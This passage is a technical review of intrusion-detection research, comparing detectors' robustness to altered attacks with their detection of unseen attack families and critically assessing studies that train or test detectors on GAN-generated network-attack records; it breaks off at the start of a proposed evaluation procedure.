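Zaro used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, because the original has serious errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced the most widespread one to CICFlowMeter. A TCP connection normally closes after each side has sent a packet with a FIN flag to show that it has no more data to send, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label, and these leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. They contain nothing about the attack, but a random forest learned to distinguish the leftovers of different attacks by details such as header length, which depend on the attack tool.

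The labels had a different problem. The dataset's makers labelled flows by address and time, so any connection between attacker and victim during an attack counted as part of it, even if the attacker sent no data. Engelen and colleagues relabelled these empty connections as "attempted" attacks, which greatly reduced some classes:

| Attack | Original flows | After repairing the flows | After removing empty connections |
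|---|---|---|---|
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 |

A random forest's F1 score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 on the original data to 0.99 on the corrected data, while its overall accuracy stayed at 0.99. On the original data, it relied partly on reset packets, a sign of a failed connection. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues counted 1,966 botnet flows, close to the original figure, so AMD-GAN's botnet generator probably learned mainly from connections that carried no botnet traffic.

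Relabelling cannot fix an attack that the dataset's makers carried out incorrectly. Their version of the Hulk tool sent the web server requests to close each connection instead of keeping it open, which made the attack ineffective. Hulk still accounts for 92% of the denial-of-service flows in the corrected data.

In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported further errors and rebuilt both CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, from the recorded packets. Zaro used this rebuilt release. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* also describes duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks with no attack label.

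Researchers do not agree on every correction. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, point out that commercial tools usually end a flow at the first FIN, so flows that follow the TCP standard may differ from those a deployed detector receives. They also found single flows with more than 100 FIN or reset flags in two earlier corrected versions. A random forest scored highly on all five versions they tested, so a high score is little evidence that the data are sound.

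Zaro then removed 384,746 exact duplicates and 28 flows with conflicting labels, which left 1,715,197 flows. The duplicates mattered most for port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers. The release by Engelen and colleagues has 159,023 port scans, but Zaro had only 7,695 distinct ones. With the duplicates left in, many test scans would have been identical to training scans. Zaro also deleted addresses, port numbers and times, so the detectors could not rely on the laboratory's addresses, as the random forest in the AMD-GAN experiment may have done.

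### Two tests of the same detectors

Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks to separate attacks from benign traffic. The networks were a 1D-CNN, which passes small filters along the list of features, and an FT-Transformer, which learns how much weight to give each feature based on the others. The alert threshold allowed a false positive rate of about 1%. Zaro repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed which flows were chosen, how they were split into training and test data, and the networks' starting values.

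For the first test, Zaro altered known attacks in up to 42 of the 82 features. Zaro assumes that an attacker can influence these 42, but not the server's replies or the TCP flags. Each feature could change by at most *ε* on a standardised logarithmic scale, which roughly limits the factor by which its value could be multiplied or divided. At *ε* = 0.2, that factor was about 1.9 for a typical feature. It would allow the brute-force record's 1,022 forward bytes to become anything from about 540 to 1,940.

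Zaro used several methods to look for harmful changes. Some followed the gradients of a neural network. A black-box search called SimBA changed one feature at a time and kept each change that lowered the detector's suspicion score. Another search tried values on either side of the thresholds inside the decision trees. The robustness score is the lowest detection rate that any of these methods produced at *ε* = 0.2 or less.

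Zaro also mixed pairs of attacks from different families:

$$x' = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad 0.3 \le \lambda \le 0.7.$$

If one flow has 2 forward packets and another has 10, mixing them equally gives a flow with 6. No attacker produced that flow, and it may not be an attack.

The second test used real attacks. Zaro removed one family, such as botnet traffic, from the training data, retrained each detector, reset its threshold and measured how many flows from that family the detector caught. Zaro did this for six families in turn and averaged the results.

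### Detection of altered and unseen attacks

These are the detection rates, in per cent:

| Attacks in the test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, unaltered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Known, altered (worst case, *ε* up to 0.2) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Mixtures of two known families | 94.8 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 70.6 |
| Held-out families, average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

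The gap between the second and last rows ranges from 24 to 72 percentage points, and every detector had a gap in every run. The detectors did worse on the mixtures than on most altered attacks, but still much better than on the held-out families.

The robustness score is also a poor guide to which detector to choose. The random forest and XGBoost had the same score, but XGBoost caught only about half as many unseen attacks as the random forest. The tree-based detectors did better than the neural networks on both tests, but with only four detectors, this is weak evidence that robustness predicts how well a detector catches new attacks.

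The gap depends partly on the averaging method. Zaro's robustness score pools all flows, so the large denial-of-service families dominate it, whereas the held-out average gives each family equal weight. Weighting the held-out families by their number of test flows reduces XGBoost's gap from 59.5 to 29.6 points and the random forest's from 23.5 to 14.5. Giving each family equal weight in both scores gives gaps of 23 to 66 points.

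The gap also depends on the limit Zaro set for alterations. At *ε* = 0.5, which allows a typical feature to change fivefold, SimBA reduced the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 18.7%, below its 25.8% rate for unseen families. Large enough changes can therefore make altered attacks harder to detect than new ones. But no single limit would give similar detection rates in both tests for every detector, because XGBoost still caught 99% of the altered attacks at *ε* = 0.5.

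### Differences between families and between runs

The averages conceal large differences between the held-out families (detection rates in per cent):

| Family left out of training | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
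| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Brute force | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |

Distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a victim together, is hardly a new kind of attack for a detector trained on ordinary denial of service. Excluding distributed attacks would lower the averages to 71.4% for the random forest, 28.2% for XGBoost, 11.0% for the 1D-CNN and 7.4% for the FT-Transformer.

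Some results varied greatly between runs. The FT-Transformer's 17.6% for botnet traffic is the average of one run in which it caught 88.2% and four in which it caught none. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. For web attacks, a single flow changes the result by three percentage points. Zaro sensibly draws no separate conclusions about the botnet and web-attack families.

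How a detector is built can matter just as much. When Zaro trained XGBoost to name the attack family instead of only separating attacks from benign traffic, its detection of unseen botnet flows rose from 21% to 90%. The same change reduced the random forest's detection of unseen port scans from 48% to 27%. An isolation forest, which trains only on benign traffic and flags unusual flows, caught 61% of the port scans, more than any of the four main detectors did, but almost none of the attacks from the other families.

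A detector can have a high area under the ROC curve and still miss most attacks. XGBoost's area for port scans was 0.949, but it caught only about 10% of the scans, because most of them scored above most benign flows yet below the alert threshold.

### Whether a weak search or faulty records caused the gap

The robustness scores might have been high simply because Zaro's searches were poor. Simonetto and colleagues found that several classifiers looked robust until a longer search defeated them. For the tree-based detectors, Zaro could rule out this explanation. The score of a set of decision trees changes only when a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds, so the number of cases to consider is finite. A mathematical solver can then prove that no permitted change would bring a flow below the alert threshold.

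Zaro ran this exact search on up to 200 flows per family in each of the five runs. At *ε* = 0.2, at least 99.8% of the flows were provably safe from evasion with the random forest and, after rounding, 100.0% with XGBoost. At *ε* = 0.5, the figures were at least 98.8% and 99.3%. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on features the attacker could not change, such as the server's replies, but did not test this. There was no exact search for the neural networks, so a better attack might lower their robustness scores and narrow their gaps.

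Faulty arithmetic was another possible cause. All the alterations were in feature space, and Zaro checked the resulting flows against the eight arithmetic identities mentioned earlier, such as the one for byte rate. On average, 74% to 93% of the altered and mixed flows broke at least one identity, depending on the method and the size of the change.

Zaro therefore repeated the gradient attacks and SimBA, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The worst-case detection rates hardly changed for the two tree-based detectors (99.8% for both), and became 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and 93.2% for the FT-Transformer. The gaps were 24 to 70 points, so the inconsistent records had not caused them. The repeat did not include the mixtures, and even a consistent record may describe traffic that no sequence of packets could produce.

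A random division of flows can also put parts of the same attack session in both the training and the test data. Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the rest. The gaps were similar to those from the random division, at 28.9 points for the random forest, 61.0 for XGBoost and 62.1 for the 1D-CNN.

The result also held on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where Zaro tested three detectors with three seeds (detection rates in per cent):

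| Attacks in the test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, altered (worst case) | 99.8 | 99.1 | 96.3 |
| Held-out families, average | 83.3 | 71.0 | 28.5 |
| Held-out brute force | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.3 |
| Held-out port scan | 44.5 | 17.9 | 11.2 |

XGBoost caught every unseen brute-force flow here but only 4% on CIC-IDS2017. A detector's results on an unseen family on one network may therefore be a poor predictor of its results on the same family on another. The two datasets come from the same institute and use similar scenarios, so they are a limited test of whether the gap is general.

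### Why a robust detector can miss a new attack

Suppose a detector has trained on floods of about 2,000 packets per second and raises an alert on anything above 500. It still catches a flood whose rate has been halved to 1,000 or doubled to 4,000. It also catches any mixture of the original flood with a slower one of 800 packets per second, because the mixture's rate lies between 800 and 2,000. But it misses the brute-force record, which has 14 packets in 5.19 seconds, or 2.7 per second.

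A variant stays near the known attack it came from, so a detector's robustness to variants depends on how far the known attacks are from its decision boundary. A new attack family may lie far from the known attacks, and the boundary was set without any data from that family, so detection depends on which side of the boundary the family happens to fall.

This explanation fits most of the results, including the perfect detection of distributed denial of service, but Zaro did not measure the distances between families. Distance also cannot explain everything, because it is the same in both directions between the two denial-of-service families, yet the neural networks caught all of one when trained on the other and about 4% in the reverse case. The boundary also depends on how varied the remaining training attacks are and how the detector generalises from them.

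### What the result implies for GAN samples

Zaro did not test any GAN, so the 24 to 72 points do not show how far a test with GAN samples would mislead. But the same reasoning applies to such a test. A perfect GAN would produce attacks with the same distribution as the known ones, and Zaro's detectors would catch about 99.9% of them. That result would overstate the detectors' ability to catch new families even more than the results on altered attacks did.

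The errors of a less accurate GAN might make its attacks harder to detect. But nothing in the GAN's training makes those errors resemble a new attack family, so a detection rate close to the true rate for unseen attacks would be a coincidence.

Zaro's experiment also does not show whether generated records are useful for training, because none of the detectors were trained on altered or generated attacks. Such training could in principle improve their detection of new families.

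### Generated records described as zero-day attacks

Peppes, Alexakis and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Zero-Day Attacks Data Samples Generated via GANs*, trained a "Zero-Day GAN" on a public table of 216,352 program files already labelled as malware or legitimate software, without leaving out any type of malware. They describe GAN output as an example of "completely unknown threats", but also report that their 200,000 generated records are "almost identical to the original". Records that close to the original data cannot also be good evidence about unknown threats. By the paper's counts, about 46% of the generated records in the evaluation set are labelled "legitimate", so they do not represent attacks.

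The paper's test results are also inconsistent. A classifier trained on the original data made 1,724 errors on 43,271 original records and 4,031 on 40,000 generated ones. On the combined set of 83,271 records, the paper reports 30,366 errors. If the researchers simply joined the two sets, the total should have been 5,755. These figures therefore cannot show how well the classifier would classify generated malware, let alone new malware.

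Mu, Shi and Dogan (2026), in *A Novel Solution for Zero-Day Attack Detection in IDS*, also say their generated traffic mimics "zero-day patterns", but they did run a suitable test. They removed all remote-to-local attacks from the NSL-KDD data used to train both the generators and the detectors. They then added 20,000 generated probes and 10,000 generated user-to-root attacks to the detectors' training data, and tested the detectors on real remote-to-local attacks.

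They compared a Wasserstein GAN with three modified versions. One has self-attention, which helps the network relate distant columns, another has a second discriminator, and the third has both. The table gives the percentage of unseen attacks that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | No generated records | Wasserstein GAN | With self-attention | With second discriminator | With both |
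|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 7.0 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 19.3 |
| CNN | 29.5 | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 14.4 | 30.0 | 38.1 | 29.4 | 13.0 |
| Decision tree | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| Average | 10.2 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 15.7 | 19.5 |

The average nearly doubled with the most elaborate generator, which is encouraging, but more than half of the gain comes from the support vector machine, and the ordinary neural network did slightly worse than without generated records. The detectors still missed about four in five of the unseen attacks, despite a false positive rate five times as high as Zaro's. Mu and colleagues tested only one held-out family.

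The generators that helped most probably did not produce the most realistic records. In a separate analysis of generators trained on all five classes, the median distance from a generated record to the nearest real one was 0.15 for the Wasserstein GAN and 8.2 for the version with both additions. Mu and colleagues scaled every feature from −1 to 1. If they measured distance on that scale across 41 columns, the largest possible distance would be 12.8, so many records from the version with both additions would have been very unlike real traffic.

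Mu and colleagues interpret the large distances as a sign of better coverage of rare and borderline cases. They also suggest that the extra records make detectors less overconfident about unfamiliar traffic. Either effect could help a detector catch new attacks even if the generated records don't resemble them. A useful control would be to add the same number of randomly altered records instead, to show whether the GAN was necessary.

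### When generated attacks might be a useful proxy

The best argument for using generated attacks as a partial substitute for unseen ones is that many new attacks closely resemble old ones. Peppes and colleagues cite a Google Project Zero count in which nine of the 18 zero-day attacks detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. If a new exploit produces traffic similar to that of an old one, realistic variations on the old traffic could be a reasonable test. For example, every detector in Zaro's study withstood moderate changes to known attacks and also caught the held-out family, distributed denial of service, which is closely related to them.

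But similar software flaws do not always produce similar flow records, and a tester cannot know whether the next attack will closely resemble a known one. A test is therefore more useful when the detector fails it. A detector that misses realistic, correctly labelled variations on a known attack is likely to miss some related attacks too, but one that catches every variation may still miss an unfamiliar port scan.

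Researchers could extend Zaro's experiment to measure how well results on GAN samples predict results on unseen attack families. For each held-out family, they would train a generator on the remaining attacks, then run the same detectors on its output and on the real held-out attacks. If the detectors that did better on generated attacks also caught more of the held-out ones, the generated attacks would be useful for choosing between detectors, even if the percentages differed. This would require many more than four detectors, but the held-out half of the experiment takes little computing time. Zaro's main experiment, with all five seeds, took 76 minutes on a single graphics card.

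## Detectors trained on generated attacks

Generated attacks are easier to evaluate as training data than as a stress test, because researchers can test the trained detector on real attacks held out from training.

Three studies show how important that check is. Menssouri and Amhoud added CTGAN-generated records of two rare web attacks to real training data. *DSRL-APT-2023* (Shadabfar, Dehghan and Sadeghian, 2025) presents a dataset in which CTGAN generated every attack. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues trained detectors on AMD-GAN's records alone, then on real and generated records together.

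| Study | Generated attacks | Attacks in the test | Baseline | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menssouri and Amhoud | 1,000 records, then SMOTE and a filter | Apparently real | A neural network without extra records | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Shadabfar and colleagues | 5,000 records of each attack type | Generated | The same detectors on the original dataset | Large rise, but on a different test |
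| Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues, generated records only | Up to 280,000 records per class | Real | Training on real records | Falls of 0.06, 0.23 and 0.20 |
| Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues, real and generated records | Enough to balance the classes | Real | No extra records, and five simpler methods | Average rises of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 |

### Extra records of two web attacks

Menssouri and Amhoud worked with CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and two of its rarest attacks, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. They trained CTGAN for 700 epochs and added 1,000 generated records. They then applied SMOTEENN, which combines SMOTE with the nearest-neighbour filter mentioned earlier, before training a small neural network and testing it on 30% of the data.

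The detector caught 14 of 16 SQL injections and 20 of 24 scripting attacks. The test attacks were probably real, because a test set drawn after generation would have contained hundreds of attacks. If 16 and 24 are 30% of each class, the data had about 53 real SQL injections and 80 real scripting attacks. The paper does not state whether CTGAN trained only on the other 70%.

The published scores are averages over six classes. The final recall of 0.95 is what one gets by averaging 14/16, 20/24 and four perfect scores. If the four common classes were also nearly perfect for the other detectors, the results for the two rare attacks were roughly these:

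| Training method | Average F1, six classes | Rare attacks caught | Rare-attack labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra records | 0.79 | 25% | 100% |
| SMOTE | 0.77 | 79% | 19% |
| CTGAN and SMOTEENN | 0.80 | 82% | 25% |
| CTGAN and SMOTEENN, focal loss | 0.84 | 85% | 40% |

The average F1 score is nearly the same in the first and third rows, although the two detectors make very different errors. One misses most rare attacks but never applies a rare-attack label wrongly. The other catches most rare attacks, but three out of four of its rare-attack labels are wrong.

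Little of this change is clearly due to CTGAN. SMOTE alone caught almost as many attacks. The test contained 40, so the difference between 79% and 82% is about one attack. The last improvement came from the focal loss, which makes training concentrate on records the network still gets wrong. Menssouri and Amhoud did not test CTGAN without SMOTEENN. By their percentages, the data contained roughly 900,000 attacks, so if SMOTE brought the rare classes close to the size of the common ones, CTGAN's 1,000 records were a small part of the resulting data.

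The study also cites earlier papers for three of its baselines, including the network without extra records. It is unclear whether all the detectors had the same training and test data.

### A dataset in which every attack is generated

An advanced persistent threat is a long intrusion in several stages, often by a government-backed group. DAPT2020 is a laboratory dataset of such intrusions, with 86,691 flows, of which 63,712 are normal. Shadabfar and colleagues trained CTGAN on it for 300 epochs and generated 5,000 records of each attack type. They added 10,000 real normal flows and named the resulting 65,000-record dataset DSRL-APT-2023.

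They tested seven detectors on each dataset with ten-fold cross-validation. This method divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats the process until each part has served as the test. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | DAPT2020 | DSRL-APT-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.98 |
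| k-nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Decision tree | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Ensemble of tree models | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The two columns come from different tests. In the right-hand column, CTGAN produced the attacks in both the training data and the test data, so the scores measure how easily a classifier can sort CTGAN's output. They don't show that any detector got better at catching real intrusions, although Shadabfar and colleagues present the new dataset as an improved version of DAPT2020 that enables better detection.

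Because all the attacks are generated and all the normal traffic is real, a detector can take a shortcut and separate them by any mark that CTGAN leaves on its records. Such marks probably exist, since CTGAN's average score for matching individual columns was only 77 out of 100. The detectors also used network addresses, the hour and the minute, which in a staged dataset can reveal the experimenters' timetable.

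A better test would be to train a detector on the generated attacks and run it on real ones from DAPT2020. This would need a new generator that was not trained on those real attacks, because Shadabfar and colleagues appear to have trained theirs on the whole dataset. They acknowledge that the generated data may not fully replicate real threats. CTGAN generates each row independently, so it cannot reproduce the sequence of stages that defines these intrusions.

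### Training on AMD-GAN's records alone

Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the most careful procedure of the three studies. They removed duplicate flows, set aside 30% of the real data for testing, and fitted both the scaling and the generators on the remaining 70%. However, their table of training counts lists 2,272,895 benign flows for CIC-IDS2017, almost as many as the whole dataset contains, so it probably gives the counts from before the split.

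They built two generated training sets for each dataset, one with the original class proportions and one with equal classes. The macro F1 scores on real test flows were:

| Dataset | Trained on real flows | Generated, original mix | Generated, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.972 | 0.815 | 0.916 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.764 | 0.524 | 0.529 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 0.882 | 0.670 | 0.684 |

Generated records were therefore a poor substitute for real ones, especially on UNSW-NB15 and Edge-IIoTset. The improvement of 10.1 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between the two kinds of generated data on CIC-IDS2017. Training on the better kind still scored 5.7 points lower than training on real data.

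Most of the drop in scores came from confusing one type of attack with another. When the detectors only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, those trained on balanced generated data scored 0.999, 0.888 and 0.990, within 0.006 of the scores of those trained on real data.

Each score in the table belongs to the best of several classifiers, and others did far worse. When LightGBM trained on balanced generated records, its score fell from 0.97 to 0.62 on CIC-IDS2017, from 0.76 to 0.28 on UNSW-NB15, and from 0.88 to 0.09 on Edge-IIoTset. Choosing the best classifier by its test score also overstates the result a user could expect, since the user has to choose before knowing that score.

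Balancing helped some classes and harmed others. The published precision and recall for botnet traffic are consistent with a test set containing only 67 botnet flows. On that count, the detector trained on the original mix caught all 67 but also mislabelled 433 other flows as botnet. After balancing, it caught 64 and mislabelled 36 others. But detection of distributed denial of service fell from 98% to 80%, and of shellcode on UNSW-NB15 from 90% to 61%.

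### AMD-GAN's records as additional training data

In a second experiment, Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues kept the real training flows and added generated ones. They compared this with several simpler methods, using four classifiers on each dataset. The table shows each method's macro F1 score, averaged over the classifiers. The last column shows each method's average rank among seven, where 1 would mean it always came first.

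| Training data | CIC-IDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | Edge-IIoTset | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flows only | 0.819 | 0.462 | 0.880 | 3.08 |
| Plus random copies | 0.819 | 0.454 | 0.878 | 4.25 |
| Plus SMOTE | 0.821 | 0.456 | 0.883 | 3.58 |
| Plus SMOTEENN | 0.818 | 0.489 | 0.895 | 2.75 |
| Plus AMD-GAN | 0.832 | 0.489 | 0.918 | 1.42 |

The two methods not shown, ADASYN and Borderline-SMOTE, are variants of SMOTE and came last.

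AMD-GAN had the best average rank, but it was not significantly better than using no extra records after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is needed because seven methods make 21 pairs, and some will differ by chance. In the researchers' test, two average ranks had to differ by at least 2.67 for the difference to be significant, and the ranks for AMD-GAN and no extra records differed by 1.66. AMD-GAN was not significantly better than SMOTE or SMOTEENN either, but it was significantly better than random copying and the other two SMOTE variants.

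Without the correction, a one-sided test comparing AMD-GAN with no extra records gives a p-value of 0.001, and AMD-GAN scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. But those 12 results are not independent, because the scores of four classifiers trained on the same data tend to rise or fall together. Three datasets are too few to establish whether adding AMD-GAN's records improves classifiers in general.

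The baseline is also a problem, because the random forest scored 0.82 on real CIC-IDS2017 flows in this experiment and 0.97 in the previous one. This unexplained gap is about ten times the 1.4 points that the random forest gained from AMD-GAN. A random forest trained only on generated records also scored higher (0.89) than one trained on real and generated records together (0.84), which makes little sense unless the two experiments differed in some other way.

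### How test attacks leak into training

Suppose someone trains CTGAN on all 53 SQL injections from the first study and only then sets 16 of them aside for testing. About 30% of the generator's training examples are test attacks, so if it produces 1,000 records, some 300 may be variations on them. A detector trained on these records will score well on the 16 test attacks even if it would miss an SQL injection recorded elsewhere, and the generator will seem to have improved the detector.

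Researchers have to split the data into training and test parts before training the generator, and train it only on the training part. In ten-fold cross-validation, this means training a new generator for each round, which takes time but is the only way to keep each test part unseen. Deleting exact copies of test flows from the training data would not help, because the generated variations are not exact copies.

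Testing on the generator's own output hides different errors. If CTGAN learns fast password guessing but never produces the slow kind, the training and test data will both lack slow attacks, and the detector's score will not reflect the gap. Splitting the data before generation does not solve this problem. Detecting the gap requires testing on real attacks, including some slow ones.

### Noise, wrong labels and near-copies

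A detector may learn to recognise the generator instead of the attack. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (Basuki and Kurniasih, 2026) contains an unusually clear case. Basuki and Kurniasih had only 29 infiltration flows from CIC-IDS2017 for training, too few for their GAN, so in one version of the training data they brought the class up to 500 by adding slight random noise to the real flows.

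Basuki and Kurniasih later added noise of the same strength to benign flows, and the detector, a TabTransformer, labelled 9.3% of them as attacks, compared with 1.9% when it was trained without the extra records. They think the detector had learned to associate the noise itself with infiltration. A GAN's typical errors, such as fractional packet counts or slightly wrong byte rates, could mislead a detector in the same way.

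Generated records can also have the wrong labels. If a generator labels what is really an ordinary web visit "SQL injection", the detector learns to raise alerts on similar visits. Such errors are most likely where attacks and benign traffic overlap. On UNSW-NB15, LightGBM scored slightly lower with AMD-GAN's records (0.458) than without them (0.465), which Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues attribute to overlapping classes.

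Near-copies add no more information to a detector's training than repeated records add to CTGAN's. The noisy infiltration flows are another example. The published scores imply that the TabTransformer caught six of the seven real infiltration flows in the test whether or not it had trained on the noisy ones, but mislabelled three other flows as infiltration with them and one without. A detector trained on hundreds of near-copies of 29 flows may fit those flows very closely without getting better at recognising new ones.

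Removing the settings that adapt AMD-GAN's training to small classes produced a similar pattern. Without them, 98.5% of the generated botnet flows were closer to a training flow than to any test flow, compared with 66% for the full version. Detectors trained on these flows had a botnet F1 score of 0.22, compared with 0.77 for the full version. Copying may not have been the only cause of the lower score, since the flows also matched the real distribution less well.

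### How extra attacks can cause false alarms

A classifier's output depends on how common attacks were in its training data. Suppose that some benign visits to a login page and some web attacks produce practically the same flow record. The real training data contain 1,000 such visits and 50 such attacks. A researcher then adds 1,950 generated attacks of the same kind:

| | Real data only | With generated attacks |
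|---|---|---|
| Benign training flows of this kind | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack training flows of this kind | 50 | 2,000 |
| Probability of attack that the detector learns | 4.8% | 66.7% |
| Alert at a threshold of 50%? | No | Yes |
| Attacks caught, out of 10 in a day | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms, from 20,000 benign visits in a day | 0 | 20,000 |

Recall for this kind of attack rises from 0 to 100%, but only because the detector raises alerts more readily. It still cannot distinguish the attacks from the visits, and a test that reports only recall would not reveal this.

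The extra records multiplied the odds of an attack by 40, from 50:1,000 to 2,000:1,000. Raising the threshold from 50% to 40/41, or 97.6%, would cancel the change. Lowering the original threshold below 4.8% could have produced the extra alerts without a generator. A fair comparison therefore sets each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on real benign traffic.

Basuki and Kurniasih used a GAN to increase web attacks from 1,744 to 6,000 in another version of their training data. The resulting detector had 95% recall and 45% precision for this class. Of about 436 web attacks in the test, it caught about 414, but it also mislabeled about 506 other flows as web attacks. These errors outnumbered the attacks caught, although even if all 506 flows were benign, they would be only 0.11% of the 454,265 benign flows in the test.

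The effect of balancing on false alarms depends on the classifier, how much the classes overlap and any class weights already in use. In the botnet results for AMD-GAN, for example, balancing did not increase false alarms.

### Tampering with the source data

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training data. *Defending the Defender* (Sheikh, Singh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks that change the labels from those that keep the labels and slightly alter the values. Either kind can make a detector learn the wrong pattern.

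A generator can multiply the damage from corrupt training records. If 5 of 50 records of a rare attack are corrupt, a generator that imitates the class faithfully will produce about 500 corrupt records among 5,000. Rare classes are especially vulnerable because each record has so much influence. The corruption is also harder to trace afterwards, because a generated record has no link to the records that shaped it. None of the three augmentation studies tested this risk.

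### Adversarial training with GAN output

Adversarial training adds altered attacks, labelled as attacks, to the training data so that the detector learns to catch them. Evaluating it requires measuring the detector's performance on ordinary traffic, on the kind of alteration used in training, and on other kinds. Two studies from 2026 used GANs for adversarial training, but neither measured performance on other kinds of alteration.

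Chehayeb, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on floods from a dataset called CICDDoS2019. They described each flow by 20 fields and replaced some of the generated values with values from benign traffic. For training, they replaced between two and six fields chosen at random. For testing, they replaced the five or nine fields that best separated attacks from benign traffic. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught:

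| Detector | Unaltered attacks, before | Five fields replaced, before | Five fields replaced, after | Nine fields replaced, before | Nine fields replaced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9 | 54.5 | 100.0 | 10.4 | 96.9 |
| Transformer | over 99 | 65.0 | 99.9 | 20.5 | 80.0 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 99.6 | 29.1 | 58.5 | 4.7 | 16.3 |

The gains are large, but the paper gives no results for unaltered traffic after retraining, so any loss in ordinary performance is unknown. The training and test attacks also came from the same generator and the same method of replacing fields. The paper describes the test traffic as unseen, but only the individual records were new to the detectors.

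Some of the improvement may come from artefacts of the generator. Chehayeb and colleagues standardised the fields, but the generator's last layer can only produce values between −1 and 1. Unless the software rescaled them, no generated value could be more than one standard deviation from the average, although many real values are. A detector might learn to recognise this narrow range.

The researchers also ran the detectors on simulated live traffic, apparently after retraining. The random forest, which had done best on the altered attacks, caught 1% of the attack traffic at its peak. The neural ensemble labelled everything an attack, including the normal traffic. The transformer caught 69% and raised no false alarms beforehand. The near-perfect scores on altered attacks were thus a poor guide to performance on different traffic, though this simulation did not test another evasion method.

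Basuki and Kurniasih did measure performance on ordinary traffic before and after. They trained a separate GAN on each of three rare classes and added the output to the training data. They also measured how often the detectors mistook benign flows for attacks after adding random noise:

| Detector | Macro F1, before | Macro F1, after | False alarms under the strongest noise, before | False alarms under the strongest noise, after |
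|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 83.0% | 86.5% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Random forest | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Decision tree | 95.9% | 95.8% | 11.1% | 49.1% |
| Shallow neural network | 75.2% | 75.3% | 38.4% | 31.0% |
| Deeper neural network | 72.7% | 73.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% |

The TabTransformer gained 3.5 points from the generated records, but a random forest trained without them still scored almost ten points higher. The two tree-based detectors used class weights and the TabTransformer did not, so weighting the rare classes might have given the TabTransformer some of the same gain. Adding the generated records did not change the decision tree's F1 score, but it more than quadrupled the false alarms under noise.

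Every detector had an F1 score of zero on the generated attacks before the extra training. Afterwards, the TabTransformer scored about 0.74 on generated botnet flows, compared with 0.59 on real ones. Basuki and Kurniasih interpret this as a gain in adversarial robustness.

A simpler explanation is that the generated flows were unlike real ones and the detectors learned to recognise them. The GAN's discriminator compares real and generated records of one attack class and never receives benign flows, so nothing rewards the generator for evading a detector, although the paper describes the GAN as looking for the boundary between benign and malicious traffic. The detectors that scored zero include the random forest, which did very well on real attacks. The deeper neural network's F1 score was 4.4 times as high on generated infiltration as on real infiltration, so its score on the real attacks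 was at most 0.23. The researchers warn that this network may have memorised the generator's characteristic patterns.

One result suggests that such training may not carry over to other attacks. The TabTransformer trained on noisy copies of infiltration flows scored zero on the GAN's version of the same attack. This is weak evidence because the GAN had failed to learn that class, but it agrees with Sheikh and colleagues' view that adversarial training works best when the defender knows every possible alteration and worst against unforeseen ones. Basuki and Kurniasih recommend testing with an independent generator or a standard gradient attack.

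### Safeguards

These results support a fairly simple procedure for anyone who wants to train a detector on generated attacks:

```
remove duplicate flows
split the real flows into training, validation and test sets
fit the scaling and the generator on the training set only

for each training set in:
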